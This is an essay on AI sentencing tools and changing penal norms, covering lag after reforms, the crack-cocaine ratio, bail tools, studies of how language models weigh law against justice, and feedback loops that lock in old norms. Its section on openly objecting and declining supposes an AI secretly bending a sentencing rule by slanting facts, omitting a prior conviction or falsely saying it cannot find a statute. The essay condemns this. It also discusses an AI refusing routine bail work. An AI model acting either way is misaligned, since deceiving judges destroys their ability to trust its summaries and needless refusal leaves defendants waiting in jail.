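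Some of the labels were wrong. In April 2006, a court gave Niki Haycock an IPP sentence for offences that the IPP law did not cover. The legal journalist Joshua Rozenberg reports in *Flaw in the IPP system* (2026) that the Court of Appeal freed him in August 2026, after he had spent nearly 18 years longer in prison than he could have expected under a lawful sentence. For two decades, any model trained on that case would have learned his sentence as the correct answer.

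### Five grams of crack

Crack and powder cocaine are two forms of the same drug. In 1986, Congress set a five-year minimum prison sentence for trafficking 5 grams of crack or 500 grams of powder, a ratio of 100 to 1. Congress acted soon after the death of the basketball player Len Bias, which early reports wrongly blamed on crack.

The most persistent critic of the sentencing ratio between crack and powder cocaine was the U.S. Sentencing Commission, which writes the federal sentencing guidelines. According to its *Report to the Congress* (2015), the Commission recommended against the ratio in 1995 and voted to treat both forms equally, but Congress blocked the change. The Commission objected again in 1997, 2002 and 2007, on the grounds that the penalties were too severe for the harm crack caused, applied mostly to low-level offenders and fell mainly on minorities. Supporters of the ratio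 thought crack brought more violence. The Commission's 1995 plan would have addressed that concern by lengthening sentences for violence itself rather than for the form of the drug.

In 2010, Congress cut the ratio to 18 to 1 by raising the five-year threshold for crack to 28 grams. The law did not cover people already sentenced, as the Congressional Research Service's *Cocaine* explains. The Commission made its matching changes to the guidelines retroactive, and 6,880 people had received shorter terms by the end of 2014. But people whose terms were kept in place by the old mandatory minimums had to wait for the First Step Act of 2018.

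By September 2021, judges had granted 4,226 sentence reductions under that act, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *First Step Act of 2018 Resentencing Provisions Retroactivity Data Report* (2022). Where the new term is known, the average sentence fell from 282 months to 209. Recipients were 32 on average at their original sentencing and 46 when a court reduced their sentence, and about 92% were Black. The Princeton School of Public and International Affairs (2024) reports that the number of people in federal custody for crack offenses has fallen by 70% since 2016, at least partly because of the 2018 act.

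A predictor trained on federal cases from the 1990s would have learned that sentences jumped at 5 grams of crack, but it would have learned nothing from the Sentencing Commission's reports, which a language model could have processed in full. Even judges who condemned the crack-to-powder ratio in open court had to impose the minimum, so their sentences looked like those of other judges.

This began to change in 2007, when the Supreme Court confirmed that judges could go below the guideline range because they disagreed with the ratio, though statutory minimums still bound them. From 2008 to 2010, the share of crack sentences within the guideline range fell, mostly because judges gave more sentences below it. Sentencing records therefore show officials' moral disagreement mainly where the law lets them act on it. If a model is trained on sentences imposed under a strict mandatory rule, its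 training data will show near-perfect agreement even if many judges hate the rule.

### How old cases outweigh a reform

Suppose a country has 20 years of robbery cases, with the same number each year. Courts used to give 10 years, but a reform 5 years ago cut the usual term to 5. The archive holds 15 years of old cases and 5 years of new ones, so the average sentence in it is

(15 × 10 + 5 × 5) / 20 = 8.75 years

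Without case dates, a model that minimises the squared gap between predicted and actual sentences will predict 8.75 years, 75% longer than the five years courts now give. A model that minimises the absolute gap will predict 10 years, the sentence before the reform, because three-quarters of the cases received that sentence.

The error shrinks slowly. If the developers retrain on the latest 20 years of cases, the average falls by three months a year. If they keep every case, it never quite reaches 5 years.

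| Years since the reform | Average in the latest 20 years | Average if every case is kept |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.75 | 8.75 |
| 10 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| 15 | 6.25 | 7.5 |
| 20 | 5.0 | 7.1 |

Equal caseloads are a generous assumption, because a reform that shortens sentences may also reduce prosecutions. Federal courts sentenced 4,730 crack offenders in 2010 and 2,366 in 2014. If the number of robbery cases in the example had also halved after the reform, the average would be about 9.3 years.

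The Commission identified 5,984 drug offenders, sentenced in the three years after the 2010 crack reform, who would have received longer terms under the old law. Their sentences averaged 71 months, instead of an estimated 106. A predictor trained only on the old rules would have recommended sentences about 50% longer.

The lag is avoidable. A model trained on dated cases can learn that sentences dropped in a particular year, and the Chinese formula that adjusts its weights after every case would also catch up. A language model's training data may include the new statute, or the user can paste it into the prompt. The danger is greatest when developers pool old and new cases, train the model once and leave it in use for years.

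### Bail tools after bail reform

A reform can also change how defendants behave. Koepke and Robinson, in *Danger Ahead*, argue that bail tools trained on data from before a reform will overstate risk after it, because the data doesn't reflect how the reform makes people safer to release. They call the results "zombie predictions".

Suppose 30 of every 100 defendants with a certain profile used to miss court. The county then starts texting people before their court dates, and the number falls to 20. A tool trained on the old records still gives these defendants a 30% risk. If judges detain everyone above 25%, they will jail people who now fall below the cut-off. The next round of data will then lack the outcomes that could have corrected the tool, because these defendants were in jail.

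The assumption that reminders work is reasonable. Alissa Fishbane, Aurelie Ouss and Anuj Shah found that text message reminders cut missed court dates by about a fifth among people summonsed for minor offences in New York City.

But a bail reform usually also changes who goes free, and this can make the tool understate the risk rather than overstate it. The old records contain outcomes only for defendants whom judges chose to release, and the reform may free others who had seemed likely to flee. Koepke and Robinson's argument is strongest for reforms that help the same defendants come to court, such as reminders, free transport or a change of date for someone who has to work. For a reform that releases many more people, only new outcome data can show which error is larger.

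### Evolving standards of decency

American constitutional law allows courts to revise penal norms. The Eighth Amendment bans "cruel and unusual punishments", and in *Trop v. Dulles* (1958) Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote that courts must read it in light of "the evolving standards of decency that mark the progress of a maturing society". The case concerned a man who had lost his citizenship for deserting during the Second World War.

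When the Supreme Court applies this test, it usually begins by counting how many states allow the punishment and how often courts impose it. The justices then judge for themselves whether the punishment is proportionate to the offender's culpability and serves a legitimate purpose.

The Court applied this method in its rulings on young offenders. In 2005 it banned the execution of people for crimes committed before they were 18, noting that 30 states already forbade it. In *Graham v. Florida* (2010), it banned life without parole for juveniles who had not killed anyone. Most states still allowed that sentence by law, but fewer than 130 people in the country were serving it, more than half of them in Florida. The Court gave more weight to how rarely the sentence was imposed than to the statutes allowing it.

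In *Miller v. Alabama* (2012), the Court went further and struck down *mandatory* life without parole for juveniles who had killed, even though more than half the states had such laws. It reasoned that children are less to blame than adults and more likely to change, so a judge must be able to consider the offender's youth. In 2016 the Court applied *Miller* to people already in prison. Henry Montgomery, who brought that case, had killed a sheriff's deputy in Louisiana in 1963, when he was 17. He left prison in 2021, at 75.

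The Court retreated the same year in *Jones v. Mississippi*. Brett Jones had killed his grandfather at 15, and a Mississippi judge had again sentenced him to life without parole after *Miller*. The Court held, six to three, that the judge did not have to find Jones beyond reform. It was enough that the judge could have chosen a lesser sentence. *Miller* still forbids making life without parole mandatory for juveniles, but it now gives them little protection from a judge who chooses that sentence. More than half the states have since banned the sentence for juveniles through their own laws or courts, so the old practice did not return everywhere.

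The Court's count and a sentence predictor both use what is usual as a guide to what is acceptable. But the justices can still reject a common punishment, as they did in *Miller*, and a predictor has no equivalent step.

Some conservative scholars prefer to judge punishments by much older practice. John Stinneford, whom Resnik debates, looks for punishments that several generations have accepted, and he condemns solitary confinement as an experiment that has repeatedly failed. Resnik also wants to end solitary confinement, but she objects to his method because generations of Americans accepted prisons that starved and shackled people. Giving an AI system a longer historical record would not solve this problem either.

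### When norms become harsher

Standards for judging a punishment cruel can move in either direction. Justice Antonin Scalia, who disliked the phrase "evolving standards", used to say that societies can rot as well as mature. In 2008 the Supreme Court banned the death penalty for raping a child, partly because only six states allowed it. Florida authorized the penalty in 2023, Tennessee in 2024 and Idaho in 2025, and supporters hoped the Court would reconsider. If enough states follow, a count of state laws could support allowing it.

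Confinement has also become harsher in several places. Louisiana restricted parole in 2024. That December, the Australian state of Queensland made children subject to adult penalties for a list of serious crimes, including mandatory life imprisonment for murder. The state government acknowledged that the change conflicted with Queensland's human rights act and overrode the act.

In England, the announcement that promised to end imprisonment for public protection (IPP) also kept other prisoners inside for longer than Parliament had planned under the Sentencing Act 2026, which was due to release many prisoners earlier. The Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister blocks hundreds more criminals from sentencing changes* (2026) excluded manslaughter, causing death by dangerous driving and historic child sex offences, after ministers had already excluded rape. The government also delayed the start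 by a month, according to Neilson's *Early release and the progression model*. The Hansard Society's *Prisoner release* reports that ministers made the exclusions without a vote in Parliament, through regulations that normally just set the date a law takes effect. The excluded prisoners will serve no longer than they would have under the old rules, so this is a partly cancelled reform rather than a new punishment.

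Other English figures are mixed. In the year to June 2026, the number of prisoners serving fixed terms of four to five years rose by 11%, while the number serving six months or less fell by 22%. The remand population, which includes people awaiting trial or sentence, fell by 13%. The charity Pact (2026) calculated that the authorities recalled more people to prison in early 2026 (13,193) than they released (12,977). In the spring of 2012 they had recalled 4,052 and released 21,616. Part of the recent increase in recalls comes from rules that favour short recalls, and from early release, which puts more people on licence.

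When a norm becomes harsher, a model trained on older cases is too lenient by current standards rather than too severe. In 2014, California's voters reduced many thefts and drug offences to misdemeanours. Ten years later they approved Proposition 36, which allows felony charges for a third theft, however small. A predictor trained on cases from the intervening decade would recommend less custody for a repeat shoplifter than the law now permits. Retraining it on the newest cases would fix that error by matching it to the 2024 vote, just as retraining after 2014 would have matched it to the opposite vote.

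## Whether AI should apply a sentencing rule that may be cruel

Retraining keeps a model up to date with the law, including laws that the judges who apply them think are wrong. Judges have faced such laws for centuries, and their responses are a useful starting point for deciding what an AI should do.

### Judges who enforced laws they opposed

Before the American Civil War, federal law required courts to help return people who had escaped from slavery. Some judges who enforced it opposed slavery. Lemuel Shaw, chief justice of Massachusetts, ruled in 1836 that a slave whose owner brought her into the state was free. But in 1851 he refused to release Thomas Sims, who had escaped from Georgia. Sims's captors took him back to Savannah and had him publicly whipped.

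In *Justice Accused* (1975), the legal scholar Robert Cover found that when law and conscience conflicted, judges like Shaw tended to exaggerate what was at stake in obeying the law, to claim that it left them no choice, and to put the responsibility on others, such as the framers of the Constitution. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in a review that the law had been less clear than these judges claimed, and that they could have found good legal grounds for ruling the other way. If he was right, some of them sent people back to slavery partly because of a mistake about the law.

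Judge Paul Cassell had a clearer rule to apply in Utah in 2004. Weldon Angelos, a 24-year-old first offender, had sold marijuana to an informant three times. He had carried a gun at two of the sales, and police found more guns at his home. Federal law required five years for the first gun count and 25 for each of the other two, a total of 55 years. Cassell noted that an aircraft hijacker would have faced about 24 years. That same day, he had sentenced a man to 22 years for beating an elderly woman to death with a log.

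Cassell called the sentence "unjust, cruel, and even irrational" and imposed it anyway, because he thought he could not strike it down under Supreme Court precedent. He asked the President to shorten it and Congress to change the law. Angelos left prison in 2016, and two years later Congress ended the 25-year additions for first offenders like him.

Judges in Cassell's position have other choices. Many apply the rule without comment, and some read it narrowly. In the early 1740s, for example, Parliament made it a capital crime to steal "sheep, or other cattle". English judges thought the last three words were too vague to justify a death sentence, so they applied the act only to sheep. Parliament then passed another act that listed bulls, cows and other animals by name.

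A judge can also refuse to impose a sentence the law requires. In 2012 Michael Hogan, a federal judge in Oregon, sentenced one rancher to three months and another to a year and a day for arson, instead of the five-year minimum, which he considered grossly disproportionate. An appeals court overruled him, and both men had to go back to prison. A judge can also resign, as J. Lawrence Irving did in San Diego in 1990 because he objected to the sentences that federal rules required. After he left, other judges still had to apply those rules to later defendants.

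### What language models do when law and justice conflict

Katz and Zamir collected about 50,000 decisions from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. In the cases, a legal rule conflicted with justice in the particular situation. The models largely ignored justice in both their decisions and their reasons when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to do justice. The laypeople and legal professionals balanced law and justice.

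Asking the models for reasons or giving them precedents hardly changed their answers. Asking them to consider sympathy for the people involved, or to predict what a judge would do, made them somewhat less rigid, but they were still much more rigid than the humans.

If the same pattern held for sentencing, a few words in a prompt could change a prison term by decades. A model told to follow the law would give Angelos 55 years without any sign of difficulty, while one told to be just might give him three and never mention the statute. Neither instruction would be likely to produce Cassell's response, which was to impose the 55 years and explain at length why that sentence was wrong.

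A model may also endorse a strict rule as morally right while applying it. Bar-Ilan University's *AI and the Law* describes experiments in which one party to a contract suffered hardship. People sometimes gave up their rights and shared the loss. GPT-4o almost never shared the loss, and it treated strict enforcement as both legally and morally correct. However, a prison term is very different from an unpaid contract, and newer models have replaced GPT-4o.

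*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) repeated with GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. In the case, a general had supplied an army that committed war crimes, and GPT-4o had to decide whether to uphold his conviction on appeal. In some versions he regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, while in others he mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse. The versions also differed in whether an earlier decision supported the conviction.

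GPT-4o mostly followed the precedent and ignored the general's character, while the judges did roughly the opposite. When the precedent supported convicting the remorseful general, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, but the judges upheld it about 40% of the time. Law students behaved much more like GPT-4o than like the judges.

Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge. They told it that sympathy influences real judges, but it still dismissed the general's good deeds in its opinions. When they told it to reason as a legal realist, someone who thinks that judges do and should consider the consequences of a ruling, it gave moral and practical reasons for upholding the same conviction. Results with newer models were mixed. Sympathy had some effect in half of the tests in which a model could read the complete documents, and in one of those the effect went against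 the remorseful general.

In *Silicon Formalism*, the same researchers gave GPT-5 a more ordinary case. A car accident had left a passenger badly injured, and the judge had to choose between the laws of two states. She would receive $750,000 for her suffering under Nebraska law, but Kansas law capped the amount at $250,000. GPT-5 chose the legally correct state's law in all 200 runs, while 61 federal judges did so 52% of the time.

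The judges may have been less careless than that figure suggests. The law called for the cap in 46% of their cases, but only 31% of them applied it, probably because some thought it unjust to deny a disfigured woman most of her compensation. They avoided the cap more often when the law was a flexible standard than when it was a fixed rule. Posner and Saran doubt that all of these decisions were errors, because the standard may have allowed a judge to choose either state's law.

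Neither experiment concerned the length of a sentence. This matters especially for the war crimes case, because remorse has little bearing on guilt but is a common reason for a shorter sentence. A model that ignores remorse on appeal might be right, and might still give it weight at sentencing.

Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JusticeAxis*, tested how models decide real criminal cases and set sentences. Law professors and practising lawyers wrote three judgments for each case. One followed the court's actual decision, one applied the statute without regard to the circumstances, and one argued from the story without a proper legal basis. The researchers then checked which judgment each model's outcome and sentence came closest to.

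GPT-5.6's answer was closest to the court's decision in 94% of 128 test cases, and Claude Sonnet 5's was closest in 84%. The four commercial models missed 53 times in total, and 39 of those answers were closest to the rigid judgment. This suggests that current models can take account of circumstances when the law allows it, and lean towards the statute when they go wrong. But the number of misses is small, and the models also received relevant statutes and similar precedents, which would have made the task easier.

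The result is less reassuring for someone sentenced under a cruel rule, because Tu and colleagues treat the court's decision as the right answer. On that measure, a model that gave Angelos 55 years, as the court did, would have scored as perfectly balanced.

### Favouritism and mercy

Formalism is attractive because two generals who did the same thing should not receive different verdicts based on how polite they were to the tribunal. The remorseful general in the experiment was also a Croat and the other was a Serb, so prejudice could easily have contributed to a judge's sympathy. Defendants who are articulate, well dressed or similar to the judge probably benefit from such sympathy every day.

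But judges also use their freedom to soften harsh laws. Posner and Saran argue that the apparent weakness of human judges is a strength, because they can depart from a rule when following it would produce a terrible result. They add that GPT-4o decided like law students, and that students are surely worse judges than professionals. This second argument is weak. Students lack experience running trials and assessing witnesses, but they could still be right to follow precedent in a case where experienced judges let their feelings decide.

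Judicial freedom can also make the law harsher. New York's bail law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return to court, but as Posner and Saran note, many judges also considered public safety. In the car accident case, a judge who avoided the cap helped the injured passenger by making the driver pay more. An AI that applied the law strictly would have prevented both outcomes.

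Whether strict obedience to a sentencing rule makes punishment harsher depends on the kind of rule. A mandatory minimum constrains only judges who want to give a shorter sentence, so obeying it strictly can only make sentences harsher. The reverse is true of a maximum. An AI that never departs from the law therefore offers no protection to someone like Angelos, who faced a very long minimum.

### Reasons to follow the law

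The main argument for obeying the rule is democratic. Voters elect the legislators who write sentencing laws, and can vote them out if the sentences are too harsh. Nobody elected the language model or the company that trained it. Federal judges don't face elections either, but elected politicians appoint them, and appeal courts can overrule them in rulings that name them. Winter observes in *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy* that AI in the courts has already put democratic principles under pressure, most notably in bail decisions.

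In *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, Avery (2026) asks whether law made by AI can be legitimate if it is indistinguishable from a good judge's work. On one view he discusses, it can't be, because law depends on people deliberating together and on a judge who makes a moral judgment in the first person. If so, an AI has no standing either to overrule a statute or to impose 55 years, which is an argument for leaving the sentence to a person.

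Equal treatment is another reason for the model to follow the rule. If it applies a 10-year minimum in one courtroom but departs from it in another because a lawyer described the case more movingly, the second defendant gains an unfair advantage. This could happen because models' answers to moral questions can change with the wording.

The AI's moral view may also be mistaken. Suppose the law requires 1,000 sentences and 50 of them are truly cruel. A model recognises 80% of the cruel ones, but also wrongly condemns 10% of the others. It will object to 40 cruel sentences and 95 acceptable ones. If it departed from the law every time it objected, about 70% of its departures would be mistakes. (These numbers are invented. Nobody seems to have measured how well a model recognises cruel sentences, and it would be hard to do, since people disagree about which ones are cruel.)

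Someone who thinks a cruel sentence is much worse than one that is too short might accept this. In the example, departing from the law still does more good than harm if each cruel sentence avoided matters more than about 2.4 times as much as each mistaken act of leniency. Many people would say it does, but they are unlikely to agree on how much more it matters, and the model's developer shouldn't decide that for them.

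A model free to depart from the law could also undermine reforms. If a legislature cut a 10-year minimum sentence to five, a model that learned what counts as fair punishment from 20 years of harsh cases might rate the new minimum as too lenient and recommend extra years. With a model that reliably follows the law, the legislature could expect the change to take effect in every court. People who hope that AI will soften cruel laws can't choose in advance which laws it will depart from.

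### Reasons to refuse

The case against obedience starts with complicity. Few people would want an AI to draft the order sending Thomas Sims back to slavery, however clear the statute. A language model probably cannot be guilty of anything, but the company that sells it and the court that uses it can be. They could also shift responsibility elsewhere, as Cover found that antislavery judges did. The judge can blame the software, the company can blame the statute, and the legislator can blame the judge who signed the order.

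AI could also enforce a cruel rule much more thoroughly than people do. Suppose 1,000 first offenders face a 10-year minimum, and a tenth of human judges find a lawful way around it, so 100 offenders get shorter terms. If all the judges instead adopt the drafts of one model that never looks for a way around the rule, all 1,000 will get at least 10 years. The sentences would be more equal, but 100 people would be worse off and nobody would be better off. Posner and Saran similarly describe the variety of human judges as a "hive-mind" that a single model may be unable to copy.

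The loss of judges' dissent may be the most serious long-term harm. Reformers cited the Angelos case for years, and it was powerful partly because a conservative judge had condemned the sentence he was imposing. If software drafts the ruling and the judge signs it, a cruel sentence might produce no protest. Legislators looking at the records would see thousands of 55-year terms imposed without objection and conclude that the rule was working.

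Much human dissent is already invisible, though. Sympathy affected the judges' decisions in the war crimes experiment, but none of them mentioned it in their written reasons. Hidden mercy helps the defendant, but Congress learns nothing from it about what is wrong with the law. It can even keep a bad law in force by sparing the people whose cases would have caused the most outrage. An AI that openly objected could be more useful to reformers than a judge who quietly gets around the rule.

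### Objecting openly, declining openly

As a middle course, the AI could apply the rule and state its objection. In the example of 1,000 sentences, it would attach 135 objections, 95 of them mistaken. A judge can read a mistaken objection in a few minutes, but a mistaken departure from the rule could release someone too early, so acting on objections requires a much more reliable model than raising them does.

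An AI's objection to a sentence has to be specific. Everyone would soon skip a line like "Some people may consider this sentence harsh", especially if it appeared every time. Cassell's comparison with the aircraft hijacker was much better, because anyone could check it and it needed no theory of punishment. A model could make such comparisons in every case. It could also report how often judges or juries had called for a shorter sentence, as Cassell did when he asked Angelos's jurors what sentence they thought was right and got a median answer of 15 years.

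An objection is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it. By the time Judge Cassell sentenced Angelos, he could not go below 55 years. Prosecutors could have prevented this earlier. They had offered to recommend 15 years if Angelos pleaded guilty, then added more gun charges when he turned the offer down. A warning about the total sentence would have been much more useful in the prosecutors' charging software than in the judge's. After sentencing, the same warning could go to the officials who advise on clemency.

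Sometimes the rule can also be read narrowly. A model asked about the phrase "sheep, or other cattle" could set out both readings, say which one spares the defendant's life, and let the judge choose. This is ordinary legal work, and leaving out the milder reading would be a mistake. But the model shouldn't pretend that a clear statute is ambiguous, because the judge would then be relying on a false account of the law.

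Openly declining is better suited to extreme cases, such as a request to draft an order to flog someone or return a person to slavery. It keeps the AI from taking part in the wrong and alerts the people in charge that something unusual is happening. But it rarely helps the defendant directly, because a clerk can write the order instead or the court can buy another model. If a model declines to process bail cases on the grounds that pretrial detention is unjust, people may wait longer in jail for a hearing.

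Someone also has to decide which cases are extreme. If a developer decides privately, it gains a veto over criminal law. It would be better to publish a short list of these cases in advance, so that courts know what they are buying and legislators can object. A 10-year term for armed robbery shouldn't be on the list, because many thoughtful people think it is deserved.

The worst option is for an AI to depart from the rule secretly. It could slant its summary of the facts, leave out an earlier conviction or falsely claim that it couldn't find the relevant statute. A few defendants might benefit, but nobody could correct its mistakes, and judges would have to doubt every summary it wrote. Human judges who quietly bend a rule are at least few, and their decisions can be appealed.

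For most disputed sentences, an AI should apply the law and state any objection clearly to somebody who can act on it. Cassell did roughly this, and Angelos still spent about 12 years in prison, so an AI's objection may also fail to prevent a long imprisonment.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Two developers have published long descriptions of how their models should behave. Apart from developers' bans on certain uses, these descriptions are the closest thing to an official answer to the question.

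OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand human values so they can use good judgment when instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of the five values is care, which includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant professional norms. These two parts of care could easily conflict in a prosecutor's office where adding gun charges is normal practice.

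*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses OpenAI's warning that a model undermines human agency if it privately decides what someone really wants, or "what future society should choose". Instead, the model should point out consequences people may have overlooked and help them reflect. It should also support correction and shutdown, and flag any disagreement with people's decisions.

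This seems to rule out departing from a harsh law on the grounds that future people will condemn it. A model might predict, perhaps correctly, that people in 2100 will regard a 55-year sentence for selling marijuana as barbaric. Under the Spec, it could mention this to a judge or legislator, but it could not treat the prediction as a decision society had already made. That is sensible, since courts have their own way of revising norms, through evolving standards of decency, and the model's prediction could be wrong.

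The Spec describes an aim, and OpenAI admits that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026). Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model how to make difficult choices. Whether to apply a cruel mandatory minimum sentence would be a good example of a difficult choice.

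Anthropic published its constitution for Claude in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's rules of action. Anthropic wants Claude to respect the rule of law and legitimate authority, and to keep a strong preference for conventional, expected behaviour. Claude may still act as a conscientious objector by voicing disagreement or declining a task it considers seriously unethical, but it may not use deception or sabotage to get its way.

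Anthropic says that human conscience and professional decency act as a backstop when the letter of the law permits something terrible, or when the law itself gets worse, and it wants this backstop to keep working as AI takes over more of society's work. This reasoning would probably apply to the order against Thomas Sims. It is much less clear that it would apply to Angelos's sentence, because the sentence was lawful, an appeals court upheld it, and the judge who called it cruel still thought it was his duty to impose it.

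## Ways to keep AI from fixing present penal norms in place

A model that objects to a 55-year sentence may help one defendant. Over thousands of cases, however, an AI's advice can also shape the records that the next AI learns from. If this goes on long enough, it could lead to lock-in, where present values become hard to revise because systems built on them keep reproducing them.

### How the loop works

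Suppose courts used to give ten years for armed robbery, but judges have come to think that five is right. A sentence predictor trained on the old cases still recommends ten. If the judges split the difference, they give seven and a half. A new model trained on those sentences then recommends seven and a half years, which no judge thinks is right.

What happens next depends on how much weight judges give the advice. If that weight is *w*, then

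sentence = *w* × AI's recommendation + (1 − *w*) × judge's own view

The table follows the example, assuming that each new model learns only from the sentences given under the previous one. In the last column, the judges' own view also moves a fifth of the way towards the sentence they have just given, since people tend to get used to what they do. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Weight on the AI | First sentences | After five retrainings | Final level if judges' views adapt |
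|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.0 years | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| 50% | 7.5 | 5.1 | 5.8 |
| 80% | 9.0 | 6.3 | 7.2 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

If the judges' views stay fixed, the loop only delays the change, unless they follow the AI completely. If their views adapt, part of the old norm survives permanently. With a weight of 80%, courts end up giving sentences of 7.2 years. By then the judges and the AI agree, so nobody has an obvious reason to investigate.

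*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) distinguishes several kinds of feedback loop, two of which matter for recidivism tools. In one, a decision affects which new data the model gets, as when a jailed defendant has no chance to miss court. In the other, the decision changes the outcome itself, as when jail makes someone more likely to offend later. The first kind disappears if new cases enter the data regardless of the decision.

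That suggests a way to weaken the loop for sentence predictors too. Before seeing the AI's recommendation, judges could write down the sentence they would give, and developers could train the next model on those figures. In the example, the next model would recommend five years straight away. This works best if courts start early, because a judge who has used the tool for ten years may no longer have an independent view.

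Language models can also learn from each other's legal work. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) warns that if models used for legal tasks are biased against consumers, training later models on their output could make the bias worse. It adds that AI-generated text is still hard to detect and keep out of training data. Courts in Canada already use AI to help write judgments, according to CBA National's *Why Canada needs AI regulation in criminal justice* (2026). Later models trained on such judgments would learn partly from earlier models.

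### What researchers have measured

Nobody seems to have measured a feedback loop between AI advice and sentencing in a real court. The best-known study of lock-in, *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025), concerns chatbots. It begins with a mathematical model of one AI and a group of people all trying to estimate an unknown number.

Each person keeps getting new but imperfect evidence about the number. The AI combines everyone's estimates, giving each a weight λ₁, and reports the result. People then give the AI's report a weight λ₂ when they update their estimates. Their one mistake is to treat the report as independent evidence even though it already contains their own opinion. They therefore count that opinion twice, and the AI then learns from their new, overconfident estimates.

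The estimates eventually reach the truth if the number of people multiplied by the weights λ₁ and λ₂ is 1 or less. If the product is more than 1, they never do, and in simulations the group became confident in a false answer. With 100 people, the product exceeds 1 when both weights exceed 0.1. Qiu and colleagues point out that large groups aren't certain to fail, because people tend to trust each member of a large group less.

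A court could easily make the same mistake. Suppose a judge sees a software warning that 100 colleagues gave sentences of about three years in similar cases. If 60 of them raised their sentences because of the same warning, only 40 of the opinions are independent, but she will probably treat all 100 as independent.

The model applies only loosely to sentencing, however, because it assumes a true answer and a steady supply of evidence about it. Judges rarely get evidence that a sentence was too long, so a mistaken norm may be harder to correct in court than in the model. But legislatures and appeal courts can change sentences from outside, and the model includes nothing like them.

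Qiu and colleagues then used a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, to simulate 100 people. The simulated people held views on four disputed topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations, and repeatedly consulted an "authority" that had formed its opinion by summarising theirs. On every topic, the group converged on a view near one end of the scale. The result held in eight runs, but a group of identical small models does not represent a group of people well.

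The real-world evidence came from 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a free website. Qiu and colleagues measured how varied the users' messages were on morality, politics and religion. Over the year, variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. However, the trend turned downwards at all three dates when a new version replaced an old one, as one would expect if models trained on recent users' opinions were reinforcing those opinions. In a stricter test that followed the most active individual users, all six measures pointed the same way, but only two were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred.

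This is a reason to look for such loops, but it is weak evidence about prisons. Sentence predictors are partly meant to reduce variety in sentencing, so a court would count the same drop in variety as a success. A better warning sign would be an average sentence that stops changing when the law changes, or when judges who don't use the tool change their minds.

The loop also depends on people following the AI's advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that risk scores had only modest effects on American judges, which suggests that judges give the AI little weight and that the loop is weak. Binding rules are more worrying. When a moderate score bars Louisiana's parole board from releasing a prisoner, he can never show that he would have stayed out of trouble.

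Later work has looked at how fast an AI needs to learn. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper by three Google DeepMind researchers, simulates people whose values adapt to changing social conditions while each person's AI assistant pulls them back towards its estimate of their past values. The strength of the pull is α, and the assistant updates its estimate at a rate λ.

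If conditions change at a steady pace, and we ignore social influence and random changes, these rules imply that people lag 1 + α/λ times as far behind as they would without the AI. If α is 0.2 and λ is 0.05, they lag five times as far behind. Raising λ to 0.2 cuts this to twice as far, so faster learning greatly reduces the lag but doesn't remove it. Tomašev and colleagues treat the values that best fit current conditions as a target, without claiming that those values are morally right. They also describe "trust traps", in which a person keeps relying on an assistant because the two agree, even though the values of both no longer fit current conditions.

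### Kenward and Sinclair's dilemma

One might try to avoid lock-in by choosing better values for the AI from the start. *Machine morality, moral progress, and the looming environmental disaster* (Kenward and Sinclair, 2021) argues that this is harder than it looks. The paper is mainly about climate change, but it mentions prison sentences as one of the decisions that machines may come to guide.

Kenward and Sinclair argue that most developers will build machines that reflect prevailing values, because people prefer moral advice that matches their own judgment and come to trust a system that keeps giving it. People may then stop thinking the question through. Kenward and Sinclair compare this to non-religious Jews who sometimes ask a rabbi to make a medical decision for them. People can also use a machine's answer as an excuse not to act on the ideals they profess. For example, a judge who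 says prisons are overused could feel less guilty about sending a shoplifter to prison if the software recommended it.

They also compare such machines with what legal scholars call "frozen accidents". English employment law still contains rules made for masters and servants, partly because newer law builds on them. A risk cut-off could become frozen in the same way if parole rules, staffing plans and prison budgets came to depend on it.

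The alternative is to give the machine more progressive values, but it is unclear whose values those should be. An engineer who encodes prevailing norms can claim at least some democratic legitimacy, while one who encodes his own idea of progress imposes the views of a small group. People may also reject the machine, because they often resent those who seem morally superior and discount advice from outsiders, and a machine is perhaps the most extreme outsider.

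The point about legitimacy is strong and applies directly to sentencing. The psychological point now looks weaker. It was a prediction, since Kenward and Sinclair knew of no research that tested it on moral advice from machines. The GPT-4o chatbots that argued for particular moral theories did shift people's moral leanings, and much of the effect lasted two weeks, so a machine with unusual values may be too persuasive.

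Lock-in is certain to be bad only if norms would otherwise have improved, which is far from guaranteed for punishment. Kenward and Sinclair's argument for the other half of the dilemma misses this. They think it is enough to show that people will sometimes listen to a conventional machine when they might have listened to a progressive human, but those people might equally have listened to someone who wanted harsher punishment. In Louisiana in 2024, a machine that kept applying the old parole norms would have worked against a change that many reformers regard as a disaster.

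For some tasks, a court can use software that makes no recommendation, whether based on consensus or on an engineer's opinion. The software can report the usual sentence, what the law allows, and how much time in custody each option involves, and leave the choice to a judge. It would still influence her, especially by what it listed first.

### Training models to follow moral change

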